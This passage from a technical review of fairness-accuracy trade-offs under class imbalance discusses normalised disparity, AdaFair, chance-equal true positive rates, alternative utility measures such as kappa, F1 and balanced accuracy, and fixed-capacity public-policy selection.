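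A simpler approach is to give each state its own cut-off. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) labels people by whether they earn more than their state's median income that year, using data from the ten most populous states over four years. Such labels would keep the classes roughly balanced in every state. If the post-processing experiment were repeated on this data and the loss in accuracy still ranged from one point to five, differences in class balance could not be the main reason for that range.

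Using state medians as cut-offs would still not make the tasks identical. Lucchesi and colleagues compared the $50,000 cut-off with state medians in Connecticut, California and Utah. They used logistic regression and measured gaps between men and women. Switching to the median changed the gap in true positive rates significantly in Utah but much less in Connecticut, where the cut-off moved by only $5,000.

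The rules for including people also affect the base rate. With California's cut-off fixed at $36,000, adding people who had not worked or had reported little or no income lowered the share of women above it from 43.8% to 29.4%. Two studies can therefore use the same state and cut-off but have very different base rates.

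## Small disparities produced by selecting few people

Comparing fairness interventions involves both the accuracy lost and the disparity that remains, and class imbalance can make both look small. If a bank approves 98% of its applicants, who come from two groups of equal size, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most four points. The same limit applies to their repayment rates when 98% of applicants repay. If the bank approved half of its applicants, the gap in approval rates could be as large as 100 points.

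### One ranking at many thresholds

Žliobaitė demonstrated the effect on the Adult dataset. She trained a logistic regression on half of the data, without sex as a feature, and scored the people in the other half. She then moved the threshold for a positive prediction from 0 to 1. The ranking of people stayed the same, but the gap between men's and women's selection rates shrank to zero as the model came close to selecting everyone or no one. Two studies of this model could therefore report very different disparities if they used different thresholds.

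Her correction divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same selection rate. The gap is largest when people queue for a limited number of places and the whole favoured group is in front. She compares this to the story of first-class passengers on the Titanic boarding the lifeboats before third class. Below, p is the overall selection rate and α is the favoured group's share of the population.

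- If p is at most α, the favoured group takes every place. Its selection rate is p/α and the other group's is zero, so the gap is p/α.
- If p is more than α, the whole favoured group gets a place and the remaining p − α go to the other group, whose selection rate is (p − α)/(1 − α). The gap is 1 − (p − α)/(1 − α), which simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − α).

In each case the expression that applies is the smaller of the two, so the largest possible gap is

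min(p/α, (1 − p)/(1 − α)).

On Adult, where men are the favoured group and make up 67.5% of people, this gives:

| Overall selection rate | Largest possible gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 7.4 points |
| 25% | 37.0 points |
| 67.5% | 100 points |
| 95% | 15.4 points |
| 99% | 3.1 points |

The normalised disparity is the actual gap as a share of this maximum. It is zero when the groups' selection rates are equal and 100% when the favoured group has complete priority. In Žliobaitė's experiment, it stayed nearly constant over a wide range of thresholds, close to its value for the labels.

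When the overall selection rate p is at most α, the normalised disparity equals 1 − r/p, where r is the other group's selection rate. It therefore depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If the majority label is negative, randomly replacing half of the predictions with it halves both r and p. The raw gap halves too, but the normalised disparity doesn't change.

### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

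Žliobaitė also compared several models on Adult at their default thresholds. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats features as independent among people with the same label. The first two models in the table use sex as a feature, while the massaged models, trained on data relabelled as described earlier, do not.

| | Selection rate | Accuracy | Raw gap | Normalised disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
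| True labels | 24.7% | 100% | 19.9 points | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression | 20.2% | 84.9% | 18.3 points | 61.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 15.4% | 81.9% | 13.5 points | 59.7% |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 points | 21.3% |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 points | 29.7% |

Naive Bayes has a raw gap 4.8 points smaller than logistic regression's, but roughly nine-tenths of that difference comes from selecting about a quarter fewer people. If logistic regression selected only 15.4% of people, as naive Bayes does, and kept its normalised disparity, its gap would be about 14.0 points. The figures imply that logistic regression selects about 26% of men and 8% of women, while naive Bayes selects a smaller share of both, about 20% and 6%.

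Both models have larger normalised disparities than the true labels, so they rank women lower than the labels do. Their raw gaps are smaller than the labels' gap, which could wrongly suggest that the models reduce the existing inequality.

Massaging, by contrast, reduces the disparity without relying on fewer selections. The massaged logistic regression selects more people than the original, and its normalised disparity falls by about two-thirds. The two massaged models have almost the same raw gap, but logistic regression does better after adjusting for the selection rate. Žliobaitė also varied the massaged models' thresholds and found that the correction was imprecise. At some selection rates it overshot and favoured women.

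The drawback of normalisation is that it ignores how many people a disparity affects. If two groups are the same size and a model selects one person in 1,000, always from the same group, the normalised disparity is 100% although the raw gap is 0.2 percentage points. The normalised figure is better for checking whether a model ranks one group below another, while the raw gap is better for counting the people who would receive a different decision. Žliobaitė recommends the raw gap when the selection rate is fixed, for example because places are limited, and the normalised figure when the rate can vary.

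In the earlier example where the employer makes offers to everyone who passes the test, the raw gap in offer rates falls with each harder job, but the normalised disparity is 12.0% for both the 50% and 21% jobs and 8.4% for the 11% job. By this measure, the first fall in the raw gap comes entirely from making fewer offers. At the 11% job, group B's offer rate also rises relative to the overall offer rate.

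### Equalized odds with most positive cases missed

Selecting few people also lowers true positive rates, which limits the gap between groups. If a model finds 10% of the positive cases in one group and fewer in the other, the gap cannot exceed ten percentage points. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) argues that many fairness methods produce low true positive rates on imbalanced data. These methods minimise overall error, and missed positive cases add little to it when positive cases are rare. Lowering the true positive rate in both groups can therefore equalise it with little increase in overall error. This is a form of levelling down when the positive label is the favourable one.

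Their alternative builds on AdaBoost, which trains a sequence of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the people whom the latest classifier got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. AdaFair adds a fairness term to this process:

1. Train a decision stump, a classifier that splits people on a single feature, on the weighted data.
2. Combine it with all the earlier stumps, and measure how far the combined model's false negative and false positive rates differ between the groups.
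3. Raise the weight of everyone the latest stump misclassified, and raise it most where the stump was confident.
4. If a misclassified person belongs to the group with the higher error rate for their true label, multiply their weight by a further 1 + u, where u is the gap in that error rate.

Suppose the combined model misses 50% of high-income women and 30% of high-income men. Then u is 0.2, and high-income women whom the latest stump misclassified get 20% more weight than ordinary boosting would give them.

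When training ends, AdaFair decides how many of the stumps to keep. It picks the number that minimises

c × balanced error + (1 − c) × overall error + disparity,

where balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy, and disparity is the sum of the gaps in the two error rates. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi recommend c = 1, which ignores overall error. They also rule out constant prediction directly. Training can stop early once the disparity reaches zero, but not if the balanced error is 50%.

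They tested AdaFair on four datasets against two earlier methods that also aim for equalized odds. Zafar and colleagues' method adds fairness constraints to logistic regression, and Krasanakis and colleagues' method repeatedly reweights the training data. Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022) repeated the experiments in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting*, but chose the number of stumps using data held out from training. They also added a version of AdaFair for demographic parity and compared it with a method that shifts AdaBoost's decision boundary.

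The table gives AdaFair's lead in percentage points. For equalized odds, the lead is over Zafar and colleagues' method on the Bank dataset and over Krasanakis and colleagues' method on the other datasets. The balanced-accuracy figures for Bank are calculated from the reported true positive and true negative rates.

| Dataset | Positive labels | True positive rate, 2019 | True positive rate, 2022 | Balanced accuracy, 2019 | Balanced accuracy, 2022 | Balanced accuracy under demographic parity, 2022 |
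|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 46% | – | – | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Adult | 24% | 29 (women), 22 (men) | 29 (women), 20 (men) | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Bank | 11% | almost 33 | almost 29 | about 13 | about 11 | 10 |
| KDD Census-Income | 6% | over 60 | over 45 | 25 | 22 | 10 |

AdaFair's lead grows as positive labels become rarer. On KDD Census-Income, AdaFair and the method of Krasanakis and colleagues both reached a disparity of about 0.02 on a scale that runs up to 2. However, the Krasanakis method identified fewer than 20% of high earners in either group, while AdaFair identified over 80% in the 2019 experiment and over 65% in the 2022 one. The two methods would look similarly fair in a report that gave only disparity and overall accuracy.

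On the nearly balanced COMPAS data, by contrast, the methods had similar balanced accuracy. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi expected this, because overall error and balanced error are almost the same when the classes are even. AdaFair found more reoffenders of both sexes but also wrongly flagged more people who did not reoffend. The method of Krasanakis and colleagues had a slightly smaller disparity.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of balanced error, since the methods differ in other ways. A cleaner test keeps AdaFair's training the same and changes only c. Going from overall error (c = 0) to balanced error (c = 1) in the 2022 experiments changed the results as follows:

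| Dataset | Change in true positive rate | Change in true negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | +12 (women), +11 (men) | −4 (women), −5 (men) |
| Bank | +16 in both groups | −1 (married), −2 (unmarried) |
| KDD Census-Income | +27 in both groups | −4 in both groups |

COMPAS again showed no significant change. AdaFair kept its disparity low at every value of c, so a model could come close to equalized odds whether it found many positive cases or few. On KDD Census-Income, the changes imply that overall accuracy fell by about two points while the model found more than an additional quarter of all high earners. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the gain in true positive rate on Bank was 56 points in the 2019 experiments, over three times the later figure.

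Two other comparisons support the explanation. SMOTEBoost, which corrects for class imbalance but not for fairness, had a higher disparity on KDD Census-Income than ordinary AdaBoost (0.36 compared with 0.28). AdaBoost may have looked fairer partly because it found fewer high earners. Iosifidis and colleagues also compared the equal-opportunity version of AdaFair with FAE, a fairness method that does correct for class imbalance, and neither was clearly better. On Bank, FAE's true positive rates were 17 points higher in both groups, but its true negative rates were 10 to 17 points lower. AdaFair's large lead therefore seems to depend on comparing it with methods that ignore the imbalance.

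### Equal true positive rates by chance

When positive cases are scarce, a gap in true positive rates can also disappear by chance. Brzezinski and colleagues studied this without using a specific dataset or classifier. They calculated six fairness measures for each of the 553 million pairs of confusion matrices mentioned earlier and checked how the results changed as the overall base rate varied from 2 positive people in 56 to 54 in 56.

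They found that exact equal opportunity becomes much more common as positive labels become rare, and equal false positive rates become more common as negative labels become rare. The frequency of exact demographic parity hardly changes. The relative size of the groups has little effect on any of these frequencies.

Suppose there are two groups of 28 people and every confusion matrix is equally likely. If each group has 14 positive people, a model can correctly identify anywhere from 0 to 14 of them, so each group's true positive rate has 15 possible values. The two rates have a one in 15 chance of being equal. If each group has only one positive person, each rate is either 0% or 100%, and the two are equal half of the time. Any difference is then 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

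A selection rate is more stable because its denominator is the whole group. Each group has 28 people however many are positive, so the rate always has 29 possible values. The chance of an exact match is 4.5% with 14 positive people in each group and 3.5% with one.

To see whether real classifiers behave similarly, Brzezinski and colleagues drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset, half of them women, with the share of high incomes ranging from 1% to 99%. They trained six types of classifier on two-thirds of each sample and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. The gap in selection rates was among the most stable measures. The gap in true positive rates became erratic when high incomes were rare, as did the gap in false positive rates when low incomes were rare.

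When few people have positive labels, the gap in true positive rates between groups can vary widely by chance. With 1% positive labels, a test set of about 363 people contains three or four high earners, or about two of each sex. If a model has a 50% chance of identifying each one, the gap has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. With balanced classes, there would be about 91 high earners of each sex, and the standard deviation would be about seven points.

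The classifiers also performed very poorly at 1%. Brzezinski and colleagues report the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which is zero whenever a model finds no positive cases. It fell from 0.83 with balanced classes to 0.05 for random forests, and from 0.75 to 0.06 for logistic regression. Many of the zero gaps in true positive rates must therefore have come from models that found no positive cases in either group.

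### Are all confusion matrices equally likely?

Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that demographic parity and equal accuracy are the most reliable of the six measures for imbalanced data. This conclusion depends on assuming that every confusion matrix is equally likely, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They defend it by arguing that it builds in fewer assumptions about the classifier, that standards for a good enough model vary, and that a model may perform badly for a while when the data changes. They also note that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often exact fairness occurs.

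The assumption matters most for demographic parity. If all matrices are equally likely, the average selection rate is 50% even when only one person in 28 is positive. Few real models would select so many people. In the small example with one positive person in each group, there are 3,136 possible pairs of matrices, and only 13 are at least as accurate as predicting a negative label for everyone. Counting only models that reach this accuracy floor gives a different picture of demographic parity:

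| Positive people in each group of 28 | Models counted | Equal true positive rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | all | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | all | 50% | 3.5% |
| 14 | at least as accurate as the floor | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| 1 | at least as accurate as the floor | 54% | 38% |

Among these more accurate models, exact demographic parity is about eight times as common with rare positive labels as with balanced classes. This is because, as Žliobaitė identified, an accurate model selects few people when positive labels are rare, and small selection rates cannot differ by much. Requiring models to reach the floor is too strict for some uses, since a bank may accept many false alarms to catch more fraud. But the steadiness of demographic parity depends on including models that select many people.

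Selecting few people also explains why the selection-rate gap varies little on the Adult samples. With about 181 people of each sex in the test set, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about five percentage points at a selection rate of 50%, but about one point at a rate of 1%. A gap that is always close to zero is stable, but we can learn little from it about how the model treats the groups.

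The assumption is less of a problem for the findings on equal opportunity. With one positive person in each group, each group's true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, whatever the classifier. The remedy is to report the number of positive cases in each group and a margin of error for the gap in true positive rates.

### Ten flagged applications in 100,000

In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) examine the bank-account fraud data, which are imbalanced in both class and group. Only about 4% of applicants are aged 50 or over. They applied learned fair representations, which re-encodes each person's data, to four versions of the training set and kept the test set's original proportions. They measured fairness as the share of older applicants flagged as fraudulent divided by the share of younger applicants flagged, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

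| Training set | Fraud | Older applicants | Fraud caught | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 1.1% | 4.3% | 0% | 99% | undefined |
| Age groups balanced | 1.1% | 50% | 0% | 99% | undefined |
| Classes balanced | 50% | 4.3% | 57% | 70% | 1.18 |
| Both balanced | 50% | 50% | 53% | 72% | 1.18 |

The method flagged nobody with the original proportions or with balanced age groups, but it flagged some people when the classes were balanced. The ratio was undefined in the first two cases because it divides zero by zero. A study that used the difference in selection rates would instead have reported zero disparity at 99% accuracy, which would have looked excellent.

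Balancing the classes produced many false positives. With both classes and ages balanced, the model flagged about 28% of all applications, and only 2% of those were fraudulent. This result comes from one method on one dataset, and Yalcin and colleagues then look for intermediate proportions that give a better compromise.

Their results for ordinary classifiers also show that a ratio can make a small disparity look large when a model flags very few people. Logistic regression, trained on the original data with no fairness intervention, had a ratio of 53. Its published scores fit a model that flagged ten of the 100,000 test applications, seven of them from older applicants. That is 0.17% of older applicants and 0.003% of younger ones, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. If one of those seven flags had gone to a younger applicant instead, the ratio would have dropped to about 34.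 Random forests had a ratio of 46, and their scores fit a model that flagged three people, two of them older.

When few people are selected, the difference between groups' selection rates can be small even if the relative disparity is large, while the ratio between them can look alarming because of a handful of decisions. The normalised disparity has the same weakness as the ratio. Publishing the number of people selected from each group would let readers see which problem applies.

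### When worse predictions narrow the gap

These examples have so few positive cases or selections that chance explains much of the results. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with far larger test sets. They trained logistic regression on two groups of 3,000 people, without using group membership as an input. Half of group A had positive labels in every simulation, while the number of people with positive labels in group B fell from 1,500 to 30. They tested the model on 5,000 people for each combination of group and label, enough to keep the margin of error for a gap in true positive rates to about two percentage points.

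As positive labels became rarer in group B, the gap widened, then narrowed at the extreme. True positive rates were falling in both groups as it narrowed, so the smaller gap was not an improvement. Someone who looked only at the gap could conclude that the most imbalanced training data produced a fairer model than moderately imbalanced data.

Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by adding synthetic people to the training data. The simplest approach makes all four combinations of group and label equally common. Their own method, ACASA, searches for the number of people to add to each combination that gives the smallest gap in true positive rates without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount. They tested both on a training set with 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative people in group A, and 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative people in group B. For these results, they generated the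 synthetic people with SMOTE, which interpolates between similar real examples.

| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| All four combinations equal | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| ACASA | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Here ACASA narrowed the gap while making much better predictions, so it did not reduce the disparity by finding fewer people. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller on data with the original proportions, and Ma and colleagues point out that the model trained on the original data may even be more accurate there.

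The accuracy limit in ACASA works less well when positive labels are very rare. In these simulations, Ma and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, measured on held-out data with the same proportions as the training set. If only 1% of people had positive labels, a model that predicted a negative label for everyone would be 99% accurate, so it would always stay within that limit, and its gap in true positive rates would be zero. The search could therefore select that model. Ma and colleagues allow for other limits, including one based on a validation set in which all four combinations count equally. On that set, the model would be only 50% accurate, so the limit would exclude it whenever the original model did noticeably better than chance.

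## Other measures of usefulness and what they do to the cost

Accuracy is one way to measure how useful a classifier is. Other measures give more weight to the rarer class, correct for chance, or count only the people selected. The same intervention can appear to reduce usefulness slightly on one measure and substantially on another, partly because always predicting the same class scores differently on each.

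### Seven measures and their values under constant prediction

In the table, A is accuracy, m is the accuracy floor, s is the selection rate and π is the base rate. A missed positive is a person with a positive label whom the model does not select.

| Measure | Formula | Under constant prediction | What it assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of headroom lost | (A of unconstrained − A of fair) / (A of unconstrained − m) | 100% if the fair model predicts the majority class | both errors cost the same |
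| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | 50% | a missed positive costs as much as (1 − π)/π false positives |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − R) / (1 − R), where R = πs + (1 − π)(1 − s) | 0 | no fixed costs; the standard is random selection at the same rate |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 if selecting nobody, 2π/(1 + π) if selecting everyone | correct rejections are worth nothing |
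| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | undefined, usually set to 0 | no fixed costs; a high score needs good results for both labels |
| Cost-weighted error | c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n | (1 − c)π if selecting nobody, c(1 − π) if selecting everyone | whatever the user sets through c |
| Precision among k selected | TP / k | impossible unless k is 0 or everyone; a random list averages π | the number of places is fixed |

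The loss of accuracy is capped, and so is the loss on any other measure, provided that constant prediction is possible and has a score. Meeting a parity criterion never has to lose more than the difference between the unconstrained classifier's score and that of the best constant prediction. The size of that difference depends on the measure. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and that one default costs a bank as much as ten wrong refusals. Approving everyone then leads to 20 defaults, which cost as much as 200 wrong refusals. The cap is therefore ten times as high as it would be if both errors cost the same.

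Kappa compares a classifier's accuracy with that of one that selects people at random at the same rate. Žliobaitė recommends it for comparing fair classifiers because their selection rates often differ. A footnote in her paper incorrectly gives a classifier that accepts everyone a kappa of 1 and an F1 equal to the base rate, π. This classifier has accuracy π, as does the random classifier with s = 1, so kappa is (π − π)/(1 − π), or 0. Its precision is π and its true positive rate is 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is about 0.40 on Adult instead of 0.25. The correction supports her argument for kappa, which is 0 whether a classifier accepts everyone or no one, while F1 is 0 if it accepts no one and depends on the base rate if it accepts everyone.

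F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. In the loan example, one model approves everyone, while a more selective model catches 15 of the 20 defaulters but wrongly refuses 40 people. If repayment is the positive label, the model that approves everyone has an F1 of 99.0% and the selective model 97.7%. If default is the positive label, their scores are 0% and 40%. A paper that reports F1 for a common positive label therefore has much the same problem as one that reports accuracy.

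*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a model's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. A weaker model therefore has a lower best threshold, so F1 can weight false positives against false negatives differently for different models. The decision about one person can also depend on who else is in the data. Someone with a 10% chance of a positive label is selected if everyone else's chance is lower, but not if everyone else's is 50%, because the threshold is then about one third. If a model cannot tell people apart, selecting everyone maximises F1, however rare positive labels are.

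The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between predictions and labels, and swapping the positive and negative classes leaves it unchanged. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer it to accuracy and F1, which they warn can be far too optimistic on imbalanced data. In the loan example, the selective model has a Matthews correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.38, even though it is 2.5 points less accurate than approving everyone. A positive value on either measure shows that a model does better than chance, but not that it is more accurate than majority-class prediction.

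### One published cost, recomputed

In Žliobaitė's experiment on Adult, relabelling some of the training data lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 84.9% to 83.5%. She also reports the base rate (24.7%) and the two models' selection rates (20.2% and 22.1%), which are enough to reconstruct both confusion matrices. Per 1,000 people:

| | True positives | False positives | Missed positives | True negatives |
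|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 149 | 53 | 98 | 700 |
| Relabelled model | 151.5 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 683.5 |

The next table shows the drop in five measures, in hundredths. The kappa figures come from Žliobaitė, and the others from the reconstructed matrices. The last column divides each drop by the original model's lead over the best constant prediction, taking the Matthews correlation of a constant prediction as 0. The drops are calculated from unrounded values.

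| Measure | Original | Relabelled | Drop | Best constant prediction | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.9 | 83.5 | 1.4 | 75.3 | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.6 | 76.1 | 0.6 | 50 | 2% |
| Kappa | 56.7 | 53.9 | 2.8 | 0 | 5% |
| F1 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 1.6 | 39.6 | 6% |
| Matthews correlation | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 0 | 5% |

The loss of 1.4 points is about 15% of the 9.6-point headroom but only about 5% of kappa. There are two reasons for the difference:

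1. Kappa has a weaker baseline. Selecting 20.2% of people at random would be 65.1% accurate, about ten points worse than selecting nobody. The original model's lead over that baseline is 19.8 points, about twice its headroom, and 1.4 points is 7% of it.
2. Kappa's baseline also moves. The relabelled model selects more people, and random selection at its higher rate would be only 64.1% accurate. Its lead over random selection is therefore 19.4 points, just 2% smaller than before. Kappa then divides the lead by the largest lead possible, 1 − R, which rises from 34.9 to 35.9 points. This brings the total drop to 5%.

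The 2% in the second step matches the figure for balanced accuracy because the two are closely related:

A − R = 2π(1 − π) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Balanced accuracy is one half plus half of the same difference between the true and false positive rates. The Matthews correlation also depends on this difference. It equals kappa when the selection rate matches the base rate. Otherwise, it is further from zero than kappa, unless both are zero.

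Balanced accuracy fell so little because the relabelled model found slightly more high earners. Its true positive rate rose from about 60% to 61%, while its true negative rate fell from 93% to 91%. Per 1,000 people, it produced 16.5 more false positives and missed 2.5 fewer high earners, so relabelling would have been an improvement if missing a high earner were more than about seven times as bad as a false positive. Because the published figures are rounded, that break-even ratio could be anywhere from about five to 11.

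Precision fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, a much larger drop than in the other measures. But the relabelled model selected 9% more people, and precision usually falls as a model selects more people. Measuring the loss for a fixed number of places would require selecting the same number of people from the top of each model's ranking.

### When a small accuracy cost really is small

If both kinds of error are equally bad, accuracy is the right measure. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to correct any wrong decision. Losing one percentage point of accuracy then adds 100 minutes of work per 1,000 decisions. This is true whether 50% or 98% of people share a label, even though at 98% the loss may be half of the headroom.

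The share of headroom measures how much of the benefit from using a model at all is lost to the fairness intervention. Someone deciding whether to keep the model needs that share, but the drop in points is the right measure for estimating the harm from extra errors.

The share of headroom lost to a fairness constraint is also unstable when headroom is small. If a model with 98.7% accuracy refuses 13 of 1,000 loan applicants, ten of whom would have defaulted, it gains ten correct decisions over majority-class prediction and loses three, so its headroom is seven. Because the model and majority-class prediction disagree on only 13 people, the 95% margin of error for the headroom is also about seven decisions. If a fairness constraint results in two fewer correct decisions, the measured share is 29%, but it would be 14% if the true headroom were 14 and undefined if the true headroom were zero.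 A paper should therefore report the headroom, with a margin of error, alongside the share.

Balanced accuracy avoids a high majority-class baseline by weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily. Menon and Williamson show that balanced error is a rescaled version of the cost-weighted error with c equal to the base rate. On Adult, missing one high earner therefore counts as much as about three false positives. When 98% of applicants repay, approving one defaulter counts as much as 49 wrong refusals. When the classes are evenly split, both kinds of error count equally.

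Few banks would weight a missed defaulter 49 times as heavily as a wrong refusal, as balanced accuracy does in the loan example. The selective model in that example refuses 40 good applicants and catches 15 of the 20 defaulters, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%. A stricter model that refused 250 good applicants and caught all 20 defaulters would score about 87%. It would catch five more defaulters but wrongly refuse 210 more good applicants, or 42 for each extra defaulter caught. A bank that loses ten times as much on a default as on a wrong refusal should keep the selective model, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

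The error weights built into balanced accuracy also complicate comparisons between datasets. Moving Adult's income cut-off from $50,000 to the median changes the weight of a missed high earner relative to a misclassified low earner from about 3:1 to 1:1, so the losses in balanced accuracy at the two cut-offs are not directly comparable. Cost-weighted error can keep this ratio fixed, but someone has to choose c, and people may disagree about how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a default. Reporting the loss for several values of c would show whether the disagreement matters.

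### Tuning both models for the same measure

Changing the measure after training can make a fairness intervention look better than it is. A model tuned for accuracy usually finds too few members of a rare class to do well on balanced accuracy. An intervention that happens to select more people may therefore raise balanced accuracy. The proper comparison is with an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy.

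In the earlier hiring example, where 21% of applicants are suitable, the unconstrained classifier tuned for balanced accuracy reaches 80.0% on that measure and the best fair classifier reaches 78.0%, so the fairness constraint lowers balanced accuracy by two points. The unconstrained classifier tuned for accuracy has a balanced accuracy of only 71.7%, so using it as the baseline makes fairness appear to add over six points.

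The problem can also occur in the other direction. Dasu and colleagues trained neural networks and kept the version with the highest F1 on held-out data. They then searched for neurons they could switch off to reduce the equalized-odds disparity without lowering F1 much. Accuracy rose on three imbalanced datasets. The table gives their test results for simulated annealing, one of their two search methods.

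| Dataset | Share with a negative label | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after | Disparity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 83% | 78.8%, 85.3% | 0.533, 0.507 | 20.6, 8.4 points |
| Bank | 88% | 84.0%, 88.8% | 0.553, 0.537 | 14.7, 7.3 points |
| Default (credit card payments) | 78% | 76.9%, 79.0% | 0.530, 0.519 | 9.0, 2.7 points |

All three original networks were less accurate than predicting a negative label for everyone. Switching off neurons made them predict negative labels more often, which raised their accuracy to slightly above that baseline. Dasu and colleagues give this explanation and treat the fall in F1 as the real loss. A reader who saw only the accuracy column could conclude that the fairness intervention had improved the networks by two to six points.

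Class balancing can produce a similar illusion with F1. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* reports that its method, Fair-SMOTE, reduces disparities while achieving better recall (the true positive rate) and F1 than earlier fairness methods. One step of Fair-SMOTE balances the classes within each group. The paper also tests ordinary class balancing with logistic regression on Adult. Randomly removing low earners from the training data raised recall from 0.42 to 0.74 and F1 from 0.54 to 0.59, but it lowered accuracy from 83% to 76% and widened the gap in selection rates from 0.21 to 0.37. The default model's F1 could therefore be improved without any fairness intervention, so a fair model's higher F1 could come from class balancing alone.

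In *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, Gittlin (2025) chose a separate threshold for each racial group in the Adult dataset to maximise balanced accuracy. For CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method, balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.8%. But the comparison model used a single threshold not tuned for balanced accuracy. Tuning that threshold might have produced much of the gain, so we cannot tell how much the group-specific thresholds contributed.

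The measure can also make fairness seem to raise error more than it does. One version of Zhao and colleagues' fairness method trained networks for balanced error, and their overall error rose considerably on Adult. A second version, which did not use balanced error for predicting the label, also greatly reduced the equalized-odds gap. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the first version's higher error to its use of balanced error for the labels. That part of the increase comes from giving the rare class more weight, and an unconstrained network trained for balanced error would probably have shown some of it too.

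Cruz and Hardt consider it a methodological error to compare methods that have different unconstrained models, and they propose "unprocessing" to correct it. Unprocessing takes a fair model's scores and chooses each group's threshold again without a fairness constraint. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one, and the difference between the two is how much the constraint reduces performance for those scores. Cruz and Hardt define unprocessing for a general classification loss, so a researcher could use it with balanced or cost-weighted error as well as accuracy.

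Unprocessing cannot restore information that an intervention has removed from the scores. If a method makes the ranking of people worse, its unprocessed version will be weak too, and comparing the two will understate how much usefulness the intervention loses. Comparing the fair model with the best available unconstrained model, tuned for the same measure, avoids this. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the theoretical counterpart to that model, the classifier with the lowest cost-weighted error within a given limit on disparity, for any choice of c.

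The same problem affects the recomputed losses on Adult. Žliobaitė's two models used default thresholds, which suit accuracy. The relabelled model selected more people, so it was probably closer to its best balanced accuracy than the original model was. The 0.6-point drop may therefore be smaller than the drop between two models tuned for balanced accuracy.

### Low costs when the number of places is fixed

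Many public services can help only a set number of people, which rules out selecting nobody or everyone. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such problems. Three came from projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for US schools. They measured usefulness as precision among the k people, buildings or projects selected.

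| Problem | Base rate | Places (k) | Groups compared | Precision relative to a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 12% | 500 | white and non-white people | over 4 times |
| Inspecting housing for serious violations, San Jose, California | 43% | 500 | higher- and lower-income areas | about 2 times |
| Supporting students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 25% | 10,000 | students much older than their classmates, and others | about 2 times |
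| Helping school projects at risk of missing their funding goal, DonorsChoose | 24% | 1,000 | poorer and less poor schools | about 2 times |

When k is fixed, precision also determines the true positive rate and accuracy for a given set of people, so all three rank models in the same order. But accuracy makes the differences look tiny. Each year's data from El Salvador covered about 300,000 students. If precision fell by ten points, the list would contain 1,000 fewer future dropouts and 1,000 more students who would have stayed. That adds 2,000 errors, which lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points.

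Rodolfa and colleagues used equal opportunity as the fairness criterion and measured disparity as the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates. Using a ratio avoids the small differences that come from selecting few people. In El Salvador, even a perfect list of 10,000 students could include only about 13% of those who would drop out.

Their intervention gave each group its own threshold while keeping the total number of places fixed:

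1. Train many models of different types on past data.
2. On a later set of cases, rank people within each group by score, and find how many to take from each group so that the true positive rates are equal and the numbers add up to k.
3. Retrain on the more recent data, apply those group numbers to a still later set of cases, and measure precision and disparity there.

They repeated this over five to ten periods for each problem. Before the intervention, disparities ranged from a 50% higher true positive rate for white people in Johnson County to a 250% disparity in El Salvador. The intervention substantially reduced these disparities, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any problem. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.84 for mental health, 0.47 for housing, 0.71 for students and 0.83 for school projects.

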